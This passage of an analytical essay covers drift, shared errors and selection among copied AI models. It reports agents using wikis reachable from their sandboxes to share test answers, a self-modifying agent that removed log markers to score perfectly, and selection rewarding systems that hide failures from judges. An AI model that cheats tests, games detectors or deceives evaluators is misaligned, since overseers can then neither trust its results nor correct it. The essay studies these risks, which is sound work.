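| Mutation rate per copy | 100 systems | 1,000 systems | 10,000 systems |
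|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

According to Madsen, one or a few variants dominate when 2*Nm* is below 1, and many coexist when it is above 1. Perfect copying is the extreme case, in which a population of any size eventually becomes uniform, though large populations take a very long time. A population of 10,000 systems needs about 6,900 generations to lose half its variety, so drift is mainly a concern where few systems serve as parents.

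### When a weak preference beats chance

Language models show this kind of drift in experiments. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had groups of agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly name the same object with made-up labels. In each exchange, one agent gave a label and another saw and remembered it. The agents came to agree on one label without any reward for doing so, and in a group of 24 GPT-4o agents, the label they settled on varied between runs. The number of exchanges needed to reach agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as Tanaka's theory predicted.

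In that theory, each agent has a probability for each label, and a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the label it receives. The randomness arises because agents send only a single label instead of all their probabilities. If they could send them all, a group that began evenly split would stay evenly split. Likewise, a copied weight file passes on the whole distribution of what a model might do, while a note usually records one thing it did. If an agent that asks for permission half the time happens to ask and writes that down, the next agent may ask more often.

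A slight bias changes the result. In a test with the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but with 800 agents "Cat" won consistently. When agents start evenly split between two labels and send one at a time, Tanaka estimates that

chance that the favoured label wins ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−*Nh*/α))

Here *h* is the strength of the bias. If α is 0.1 and *h* is 0.001, an agent with no other preference picks the favoured label 50.025 per cent of the time. Detecting such a bias by testing one agent would take millions of trials. With the same values, the label wins 52 per cent of the time among 8 agents, 69 per cent among 80 and 99.97 per cent among 800. A larger population is therefore less affected by chance but much more affected by any bias its members share, and copies of one model share all their biases.

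### Names and wording on a small wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, and used the wikis to pass one another answers to a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it could have seen in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. They studied 1,201 user names and 5,929 edits, leaving out accounts that never wrote on a page about the test questions. Half of the names were active for two hours or less. The agents remembered nothing afterwards, so one group could influence the next only through the pages.

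The wiki required a user name, and the agents assembled theirs from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The names contained 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones, and the eight most common made up nearly half of the total. An agent's chance of using a piece was close to that piece's share of recent names. If two of the last ten names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it. Older names had little influence.

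De Marzo and colleagues then simulated newcomers who each build a name from three pieces. Each piece has a 0.93 probability of being copied at random from the last 30 names and a 0.07 probability of being newly invented. This innovation rate is the *m* of the neutral model, and at that rate many variants circulate at once. On the wiki, about two of the five most used pieces changed from one day to the next. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, with the top one in 477 names, compared with 256 and 432 in the record. These matches are weak evidence, because the researchers chose 0.07 to fit those two numbers. The simulation also reproduced the frequencies of the pieces between the most and least used, which is stronger evidence.

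Even a good fit doesn't prove that the agents had no preferences. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) points out that in studies of human culture, other processes may produce the same patterns as neutral copying. For example, some people may follow the majority while others seek novelty, and Madsen notes that these effects can cancel out across a population. Some names may also have reflected the agents' tasks. De Marzo and colleagues list "OECD" among the pieces that became popular only because somebody used them first, but the OECD was also a source of test questions.

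The evidence on wording is stronger, because some of the terms did not exist before the wiki. The researchers tracked 17 conventions in which two forms competed, and compared each agent's first choice with the forms already on the page. The *floor* is how often an agent uses a form that it can't see on the page, which the researchers interpret as its own habit. The table adds the floors for both forms. A slope of 1 would mean that agents copy forms in exact proportion to their share on the page.

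| Type of convention | Example | Slope | Combined floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

When the page and the most recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, the agent followed the page 72 per cent of the time, so each page became fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another.

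De Marzo and colleagues describe the choice between forms A and B with two floors, *μ*(A) and *μ*(B):

chance of writing A = *μ*(A) + (1 − *μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) × share of A in view

If agents apply this rule repeatedly, the average share of A moves towards *μ*(A) / (*μ*(A) + *μ*(B)), whatever its starting value. This share is an attractor, like those in retold text. Each round closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to the combined floor, so the gap halves in about two rounds for typographic habits and about seven for coined names. Coined names can therefore drift much further from the model's default.

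This makes newly coined material the easiest to plant. Agents also tended to write on whatever page had just changed. A page that took up ten lines in the list of recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a new writer as a page with one line. The number of agents already on the page made little difference. Whoever wrote first, or wrote while the others were quiet, could set a convention for everyone who arrived later. The copying also helped the agents by giving newcomers a common vocabulary and leading them to the same few pages.

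### From wording to values

User names and wording are not values, since an agent can write "R4" without favouring one outcome over another and may stop writing it once the page is out of view. The closest thing to a value in this episode was the agents' willingness to share test answers. The record can't show whether that willingness spread by copying, because agents that read the answers and declined to add any left no edits.

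An experiment could test whether values spread in the same way. Researchers could give agents notes about earlier agents, randomly varying the share who asked before deleting files, and log what each agent read. They could then remove the notes and give the agents a different task, where asking takes time and deleting has consequences. If agents whose notes showed more asking still asked more often, the notes would have changed something closer to a value than a user name is.

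The lowest rates at which agents ask and fail to ask, whatever examples they have seen, would probably matter most. Suppose agents still ask 90 per cent of the time after seeing only careless examples, and fail to ask 2 per cent of the time after seeing only careful ones. The population would then settle at about 98 per cent asking, and a few early writers could hardly change that. If those rates were 5 and 4 per cent instead, the average would settle near 56 per cent, and a small group could stay far from that average for a long time. Training sets these rates, and every exact copy inherits them.

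### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a company sends the same request to 1,000 copies of the model that asks before deleting files 97 per cent of the time. If its failures are random, about 30 copies will delete files without asking. If the failures depend on the request, all 1,000 copies will fail on 3 requests in 100. The average failure rate is the same, but the company may be able to recover from 30 mistakes but not from 1,000 at once.

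The effect on checking is just as large. If one system misses 3 per cent of dangerous commands and an independent reviewer has the same failure rate, 0.09 per cent get past both. If the reviewer is a copy with the same blind spots, 3 per cent get past both, about 33 times as many.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this dependence in 18,000 runs, scored by a program rather than a model. One agent did part of a job and handed it to another. When both ran on the same model, Mistral Small, both failed in 90 per cent of the runs in which at least one failed. The handover may explain some of this, because the second agent works from the first one's output. But replacing one agent with a different model weakened the link in all six comparisons, so sharing a model was part of the cause. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement.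 The 90 per cent figure also depends on how often each agent fails, and the researchers warn that measures of this kind can rank two set-ups in the wrong order.

Models that are not copies also share errors, though less completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Two closely related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models. As models improve, replacing a copy with a rival company's model may therefore give less protection against shared errors than it seems to.

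Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview at any firm. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent still got none. With completely independent rankings, the figure would be about 0.3 per cent. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview, but the models' rankings are still far from independent.

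Models can agree closely for reasons other than a common origin. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but a surprising event makes almost any forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that two models may agree only because they both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. How much agreement is too much depends on what we assume about the questions.

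Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, partly allow for this by estimating how often two models would give the same wrong answer to each question by chance. They measured how different two models are by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts. If the two sets of replies compress much better together than separately, the models write in similar patterns. Across 38 models, pairs with more distinct patterns tended to share fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, even when their replies were equally close in meaning and the models equally capable. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Exact copies differ in this way only because of their prompts, tools and random sampling.

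Teams of agents can reduce errors overall without removing the errors they share. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams writing and reviewing code cut security flaws by up to 50 per cent, but some types of flaw became more common over successive rounds. Many of these types were the same in different models, so an attacker who learned to exploit one could attack otherwise unrelated programs.

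Selection can't remove a flaw that every system has. If 1 in 100 agents has a safer rule, users who prefer that agent can spread the rule. If drift has already removed the rule from every agent, users can't select for it, and someone has to write it again.

### The case for uniform copies

Uniformity also has advantages, most obviously in testing. It takes 3,000 sessions without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, and the result also applies to every exact copy used in the same way. Testing 100 different models to the same standard would take about 300,000 sessions.

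A flaw also shows up sooner when every copy has it. Suppose 1,000 copies handle 100 sessions each per day, and a flaw appears once in 100,000 sessions. It will appear about once a day. If only one of 1,000 different systems had the flaw, it would appear about once in 1,000 days. It would do far less harm in total, but it could go unexplained for years. Once developers understand a flaw in a shared weight file, they can replace the file everywhere, whereas 1,000 different systems might each need their own diagnosis, repair and tests.

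In a related argument from the economics of hiring, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research in which a shared scoring rule can help applicants find suitable jobs, although it makes outcomes more variable for those at higher risk. Kim and colleagues explain that employers who all rank people the same way make several offers to the same applicants, who can then choose between them. Applicants benefit on average, but the 75 per cent left out in the simulation with one shared model are worse off.

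Whether identical copies are safer than varied ones depends largely on whether people can notice a failure before it happens in every copy. Identical copies are safer when mistakes are frequent and reversible, because developers can learn enough from the first few incidents to fix the rest. If mistakes are rare and irreversible, variety is safer, particularly when one event can trigger them in every copy on the same day. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes one copy delete its backups can send the same prompt to all of them within minutes, long before anyone has prepared a new weight file.

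Developers can get some of the advantages of both identical copies and variety. They can run identical copies for the work and use a different model to review risky actions, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that the reviewer will miss some of the same things. They can also give a new version to 1 per cent of the copies first, so that a faulty update doesn't reach them all. None of this works for weights that other people have downloaded, because the developer can't replace those files, and any flaw in them lasts for as long as anyone runs them.

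## Can improvements accumulate if copies contain no errors?

Copying errors damage good designs, but occasionally one produces a better design. Perfect copying avoids the damage but never produces anything new, so a population of perfect copiers can improve only through selection among the designs it already has.

A theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 says how far that takes a population. Harris proves it for the standard model of biological evolution, before he turns to AI. If every offspring is exactly like its parent, then in each generation

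rise in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

Suppose that 90 of 100 systems leave one copy each and 10 leave two. The average number of copies is 1.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the average rises by about 0.08 in the next generation. The better systems' share grows from 10 per cent to 18, then 31, then 47. Once nearly every system is of the better kind, the variance is close to zero and the average levels off at 2. Selection can spread the best of the original 100 systems, but it can't produce a better one. If all 100 started as copies of one weight file, the variance is zero from the start and nothing improves.

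New variants have to come from somewhere, and copying error is only one possible source.

### Navigators with good and bad memories

A homing pigeon that repeatedly flies home from the same place settles on a habitual route, which is usually longer than necessary. In experiments where pigeons flew in pairs and a newcomer regularly replaced the more experienced bird, the routes became shorter over the generations. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024) reproduced this with simulated agents that follow four rules: head roughly towards the goal, stay near your partner, follow the landmarks you remember, and avoid sharp turns. The agents don't compare routes or try to teach each other.

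Each simulation lasted 60 journeys, and a newcomer replaced the more experienced agent after every 12. Dalmaijer measured a route's efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, so a perfect route scores 1. At the settings that favoured improvement most, efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation. Pairs and single agents that were never replaced gained 0.0001 or less.

The improvement comes from the newcomer. The experienced agent follows its remembered route, including the detours. The newcomer has no such route, so it tends to veer towards the goal more than its partner does. Because the two stay close together, they fly a slightly straighter line. The newcomer memorises that line and later leads the next newcomer along it.

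The later version of the study varied how precisely the agents remembered their routes, and its results don't support the idea that copying errors drive progress. The earlier version, Dalmaijer (2022), *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, could be read as evidence for that idea because it suggested that rudimentary cumulative culture emerges in systems that seek company and remember imprecisely.

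| Precision of route memory | Gain in efficiency per generation |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.043 |
| Normal | 0.091 |
| High | 0.090 |
| Practically perfect | 0.092 |

Near-perfect memory did not reduce the gain, but poor memory halved it. The gain almost vanished when Dalmaijer replaced the remembered route with noise, so memory was essential. In this simulation, accurate memory preserved the improvements that newcomers introduced.

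The effect of replacement was small at the settings that produced the best final routes, where pairs with newcomers finished at 0.884 and stable pairs at 0.875. Improvement also stops once the route is straight. And the newcomers know roughly where home is, so their variation has a useful direction from the start.

An exact copy of an AI model could not act as the newcomer, because it has the same habits as the original. A different model, a person or new training data might be able to.

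### Populations that mutated their own weights

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested what happens when copying does introduce variation. Hintze takes it as known that a model whose weight file is copied exactly can replicate but cannot evolve, because selection has no variation to act on. The experiments therefore made occasional random changes to the weights that children inherited. The models were very small, with 10,761 weights each, and those that did better at a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, left more children.

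Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The number of weights and the mutation rate determine how many children are exact copies.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average changed weights per child | Children identical to their parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 0.00003 | 0.32 | 72% |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 0.000003 | 0.03 | 97% |

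The first model handled 40 of the game's 80 trials correctly. At every mutation rate, the models that could still reproduce improved a little and then stalled at an average of 57 to 60 per cent, and no population came close to a perfect score.

Meanwhile, fewer and fewer models could reproduce, and the decline was faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Biologists call this *mutational meltdown*. In a small population, harmful mutations build up faster than selection removes them, until too few members can reproduce. These models were especially vulnerable because the same weights controlled both copying and playing. Most of what the weights had to encode was for copying, so most mutations that had any effect damaged it.

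At the highest mutation rate, 12 populations avoided extinction because a mutation disabled the step that introduced mutations, and its carriers took over. This change arose independently in each population. Afterwards every child had exactly the same weights as its parent, and adaptation stopped.

A parent that never mutates wins in this way because it loses no children to harmful mutations. At the highest mutation rate, 66 per cent of an ordinary parent's children carry at least one change. If a third of those children can't reproduce, a parent that makes only exact copies leaves 28 per cent more working children. Its descendants will miss out on later improvements, but that doesn't affect how many children it leaves today.

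Developers might try to prevent freezing by rewarding novelty or penalising exact copies. Hintze tried the penalty, giving a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent. All 80 populations, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. Some melted down, and in others too few children differed from their parents. At the lowest rate in the table, only about three children in 100 differ, so there is a 4 per cent chance in each generation that none do. A population would therefore last about 25 generations on average, even if every mutation were harmless.

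Selection also favoured accuracy in populations that began as bad copiers. In another of Hintze's experiments, only 5.5 per cent of the first model's offspring were exact copies. The population nearly died out, with 7 to 12 of its 100 members viable in the first three generations. By generation 16, two mutations that improved copying had spread to every viable model, and 92 per cent of offspring were exact. Selection lowers mutation rates in living things too, but chance and the resources that accuracy requires keep those rates above zero, whereas a language model can be copied without any errors.

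This evidence comes from one manuscript by one author, which studied networks millions of times smaller than a 70-billion-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the programs, ran the experiments and helped to analyse the results, which Hintze reviewed. The populations were also small, so chance had a strong effect. The experiments show that self-mutating models can melt down or freeze, and they give good reason to expect it, but they don't show how often larger systems would.

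### When mutation can't break the copier

Random changes to weights did produce complicated new behaviour in a much larger simulation. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated worlds whose populations could reach 60,000 or more creatures, each controlled by its own network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights. Any creature that gathered enough food and water could have a child, and no separate score decided which creatures reproduced. The child received its parent's weights with a small random change to every adjustable one, so hardly any child can have been an exact copy. Populations still evolved long journeys inland to collect food, and creatures with vision became efficient hunters, making 0.73 kills per attack in the largest worlds, compared with 0.24 for blind ones.

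The simulator did the copying, so mutations could not damage it as they could in Hintze's populations, where every mutation risked damaging the copier. The difference in population size probably mattered too. Bejjani and colleagues compared four large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area. Creatures with a compass learned to fetch distant food in all four large worlds. None of those populations died out, but many of the small populations did.

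Hintze got a similar result by protecting the copier from most variation. Each child inherited a table of 64 instructions for the game, with about four changed from its parent's, while the rest of the inherited material usually came through unchanged. The lineage went from 47.5 per cent to a perfect score in 107 steps. Accurate copying and frequent invention were compatible because they applied to different material. Copying an ordinary weight file has the same advantage, because the software that copies the file is not stored in the weights.

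Whatever selection did not reward got worse. In a separate lineage, Hintze included 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but did not reward the model for knowing them. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 entries had changed and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. In the game lineage, the part that produced the variation damaged itself at step 97 and could no longer write three of the twelve possible instructions. A value that nobody tests can degrade in the same way.

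### Errors that only lose things

Copying can introduce many errors without producing any useful changes. Hintze also trained a child model from a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights. The child had the same architecture but started from random weights. Hintze trained it on text generated by the parent to match the parent's full list of probabilities for each next token.

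After about two billion tokens, the child had recovered around a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. For example, if the parent scored 55 per cent on a test where guessing scores 25, the child would score about 35. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 per cent of the margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the child might recover much more with further training.

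The same child learned to reproduce a short fixed text almost perfectly, because its training repeated that text at regular intervals. The same copying step was nearly exact for one kind of content and poor for another. A few written principles repeated this way could survive word for word in a model that had lost much of the knowledge needed to apply them.

The child agreed with its parent most closely on text like the parent's own samples, and it retained more of the facts that the parent was most confident in. Its copying errors therefore favoured the ordinary over the unusual, which would hinder discovery. These errors would also compound. If every generation recovered a third of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have a ninth of the original's and a great-grandchild a twenty-seventh. Hintze expects further losses of this kind but measured only the first generation, with one small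 model and a few days of computing.

### Descent as a tree of designs

A system that designs its successor changes the design on purpose, so it doesn't need copying errors. In Harris's tree of possible programs, the programs determine which designs appear, and people set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get.

Average fitness can fall in this model because selection works only when there are alternatives. If each program can design only one successor, people have nothing to choose between, so fitness follows whatever path the designs take. Even when there are alternatives, an excellent program may design poor successors.

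Harris therefore ranks programs by their *lineage exponent*, the long-run growth per generation of all their descendants combined. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. After four generations, A's line has grown to 2 × 1.1³, or about 2.7 times its original size, and B's to 1.5³, or about 3.4 times. B's line stays ahead from then on, although a developer who tested only the current models would have chosen A.

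### Locked copies

Average fitness converges on the best attainable level because of locked copies, which reproduce only their own design. Harris uses *η* for the minimum chance that a program produces a locked copy.

For example, suppose a program has a fitness of 3 but is bad at designing successors. A tenth of its offspring are locked copies. The rest are new designs, and they and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. The table starts with one unit of the original program.

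| Generation | Locked copies | New designs | Locked share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 2.7 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 90% | 2.8 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 96% | 2.9 |

Because of the locked copies, the bad redesign sets the population back a few generations instead of permanently lowering its average fitness from 3 to 1.

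The general proof follows the same reasoning. For any level of fitness slightly below the best that the tree can reach, some program eventually exceeds that level, and its locked copies multiply faster than the level requires. All the other programs together grow more slowly, because the good ones among them lose at least a share *η* of their offspring to the locked group in every generation. The locked copies above that level therefore take over. Since this holds for any level below the best, average fitness converges on the best.

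A weaker guarantee, that every program has some minimum chance of producing a child at least as fit as itself, isn't enough. Average fitness can then oscillate forever, because that child may itself produce mostly unfit ones. Fitness must also have an upper limit. Otherwise a new program can be so fit that its children outnumber those of all the earlier locked copies, and if most of those children are useless, much of the next generation will be too.

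Harris also proves that the locked copies' share of the population approaches 100 per cent. His model tracks proportions, so even a billionth of the population can keep producing new designs. A company with 1,000 systems would eventually have only locked copies, and the search would stop at the best design at the time. Hintze's 12 frozen populations ended this way, as exact copies of models that played badly. A developer who relies on locked copies would therefore have to reserve some computing power for systems that are still changing, even while those systems perform worse.

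### When people decide who reproduces

Locked copies preserve whatever traits gain a system computing power. If people allocate that power by judging a system's answers, a system can gain it by being capable or by seeming capable, so selection in Harris's model favours deception as well as real ability.

Suppose an honest system has an ability worth 8 points and scores 8. A rival has an ability worth 7 but adds 3 points by hiding its failures, so it scores 10. If each score sets the system's share of computing power, the ratio of the rival's share to the honest system's grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation, or about ninefold over ten generations. The highest-scoring possible design is as capable and as deceptive as possible, and locked copies make the population converge on it more reliably. This can happen without any system wanting to deceive anyone, as long as some designs mislead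 the judges more than others and their descendants inherit the tendency.

Harris's remedy of using objective measures works where a program can check the answer, but honesty and tact can't be checked this way. Even with an objective measure, the fittest programs may not be the ones people want. Harris proves that if the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and varies smoothly, the population's usefulness converges on the value found at the highest fitness, which might be high or low. The theorem also allows a few bad programs at every stage, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single bad program could cause one.

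The model leaves out communication between systems, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to people or other systems. A system that could study its evaluators would probably find ways to mislead them sooner than blind sorting would produce a program that misleads them.

### Deliberate edits

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares three ways for a population to adjust when its environment changes, and shows how much faster deliberate change can be than waiting for a lucky variant. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds and the other fails. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the chance that the action succeeds. In the paper's numerical example, one action's chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. The table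 gives the average time until the population has recovered 99 per cent of the growth it was losing.

| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Offspring copy their parents exactly; the better-adapted lineage grows faster | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | A system also edits its behaviour before learning | 6.2 |
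| Agent-directed, ten variants | It makes ten edited versions and keeps the best | 3.9 |

The Lamarckian figure comes from multiplying the gap by 0.9 each generation, which leaves about a tenth of it after 22 generations. The lost growth depends roughly on the square of the gap, so it falls to about a hundredth of its original size. Each edited version in the example closes a random share of the gap, up to half. Making more versions helps less and less, because the best of ten is rarely much better than the best of five.

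The Darwinian case combines perfect copying with selection. The model contains no mutation, so the population can adapt only because one individual in 10,000 starts with the new behaviour. Learning and editing can both produce adaptation even if nobody starts with it.

The exact speeds mean little for real systems because the model assumes that every edit moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always picks the best version. Most edits to a real program or AI model are probably useless or harmful, so a developer needs a way to discard them.

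### Checkpoints and rollback

Developers work on copies so that they can discard bad edits. A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model, usually its weights at some point in training. The developer duplicates the checkpoint, changes the duplicate by training it further or rewriting its instructions, and tests the result. If the result is better, the developer saves it as the next checkpoint. Otherwise the developer returns to the old one, a step called *rollback*.

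In Hintze's populations of models that mutated their own weights, a single mutation rate governed both how well the models kept what they had and how much they explored, so raising one lowered the other. Checkpoints separate the two, because a developer can make any edit, however drastic, and still have the saved file.

Suppose a developer tries 100 edits to a model, of which 5 would improve it by one point and 95 would make it worse by one point. The developer's test passes all 5 improvements but also some of the harmful edits.

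| Procedure | Improvements kept | Harmful edits kept | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every edit | 5 | 95 | −90 |
| Roll back, perfect test | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Roll back, test passes 1% of harmful edits | 5 | about 1 | +4 |
| Roll back, test passes 5% of harmful edits | 5 | about 4.8 | +0.3 |
| Roll back, test passes 10% of harmful edits | 5 | 9.5 | −4.5 |

With these numbers, progress stops when the test passes more than 5.3 per cent of the harmful edits. This limit resembles Eigen's error threshold, except that it applies to the accuracy of the test, and copying is perfect. Past the limit, making edits faster makes the model get worse faster.

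Rollback restores only files. It can't bring back a database that the faulty version deleted, recall a student model trained on that version's output, or remove copies that other people have downloaded. It also works only if someone notices the fault while the old checkpoint still exists. At 140 gigabytes each, 100 checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model take up 14 terabytes, so storage alone is rarely a good reason to delete them.

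In Harris's model, a design can be worse than its parent but lead to something much better, and developers who roll back every edit that lowers the score would discard all such designs. They can instead keep several branches and perhaps combine their strengths. In Lewis and Laland's simulations, combination mattered more than invention from scratch. But poor variants persisted alongside good ones when a group kept almost everything and modified it often, so someone still has to choose between the branches.

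### Better by whose measure?

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* also considers the case where the evaluator has the wrong target. The edited lineage approaches that target as quickly as it would the right one, and its score keeps improving as it does. Making a larger number of edited versions gets it to the wrong target sooner.

The population can still recover if some members have kept the right behaviour and real outcomes decide who reproduces, but recovery may be slow. Suppose that the best share is 60 per cent and the evaluator rewards 50 per cent. Individuals with the right behaviour then have a growth advantage of only about 2 per cent per generation. If they start as one in 10,000 of the population, they need roughly 450 generations to become half of it, whereas the edited lineage settles on the wrong answer within a few generations.

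The paper's real example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. The evaluators wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and special markers in the logs helped detect these claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. It was the best version so far by the selector's measure, and a checkpoint would have preserved it exactly.

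Selecting for the wrong thing can also destroy a population. Hintze once chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population went extinct in generation 18.

A slower version of the problem can affect values, because a developer normally selects for something else. Suppose a model asks before deleting files in 97 of 100 cases, and its developer accepts 30 edits in a row because each one makes the model better at programming. Retraining for a task often shifts unrelated behaviour. If every edit lowers the rate of asking by one point, the final model asks in 67 of 100 cases. If each edit instead raises or lowers the rate by one point at random, the final rate will typically be five or six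 points from where it started. Reliably detecting a one-point change between neighbouring versions takes about 5,000 cases per version, so a test of 100 cases isn't enough.

Exact copies make this drift easier to catch because the first checkpoint is still available and its behavior hasn't changed. The developer can compare each new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor, and a small test is then enough to reveal a fall from 97 to 67. People who pass on a craft can't make this comparison once the first maker has died. Someone still has to think of testing the value.

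It also shows only that the value has changed. The simulated navigators had a straight line to aim for, so any shorter route was an improvement. There is no comparable target for how often a model should interrupt people to ask permission. A developer might raise the rate from 97 to 100 per cent and find that users, tired of being asked, approve everything without reading it. The developer can reverse the change if it has kept the old checkpoint.
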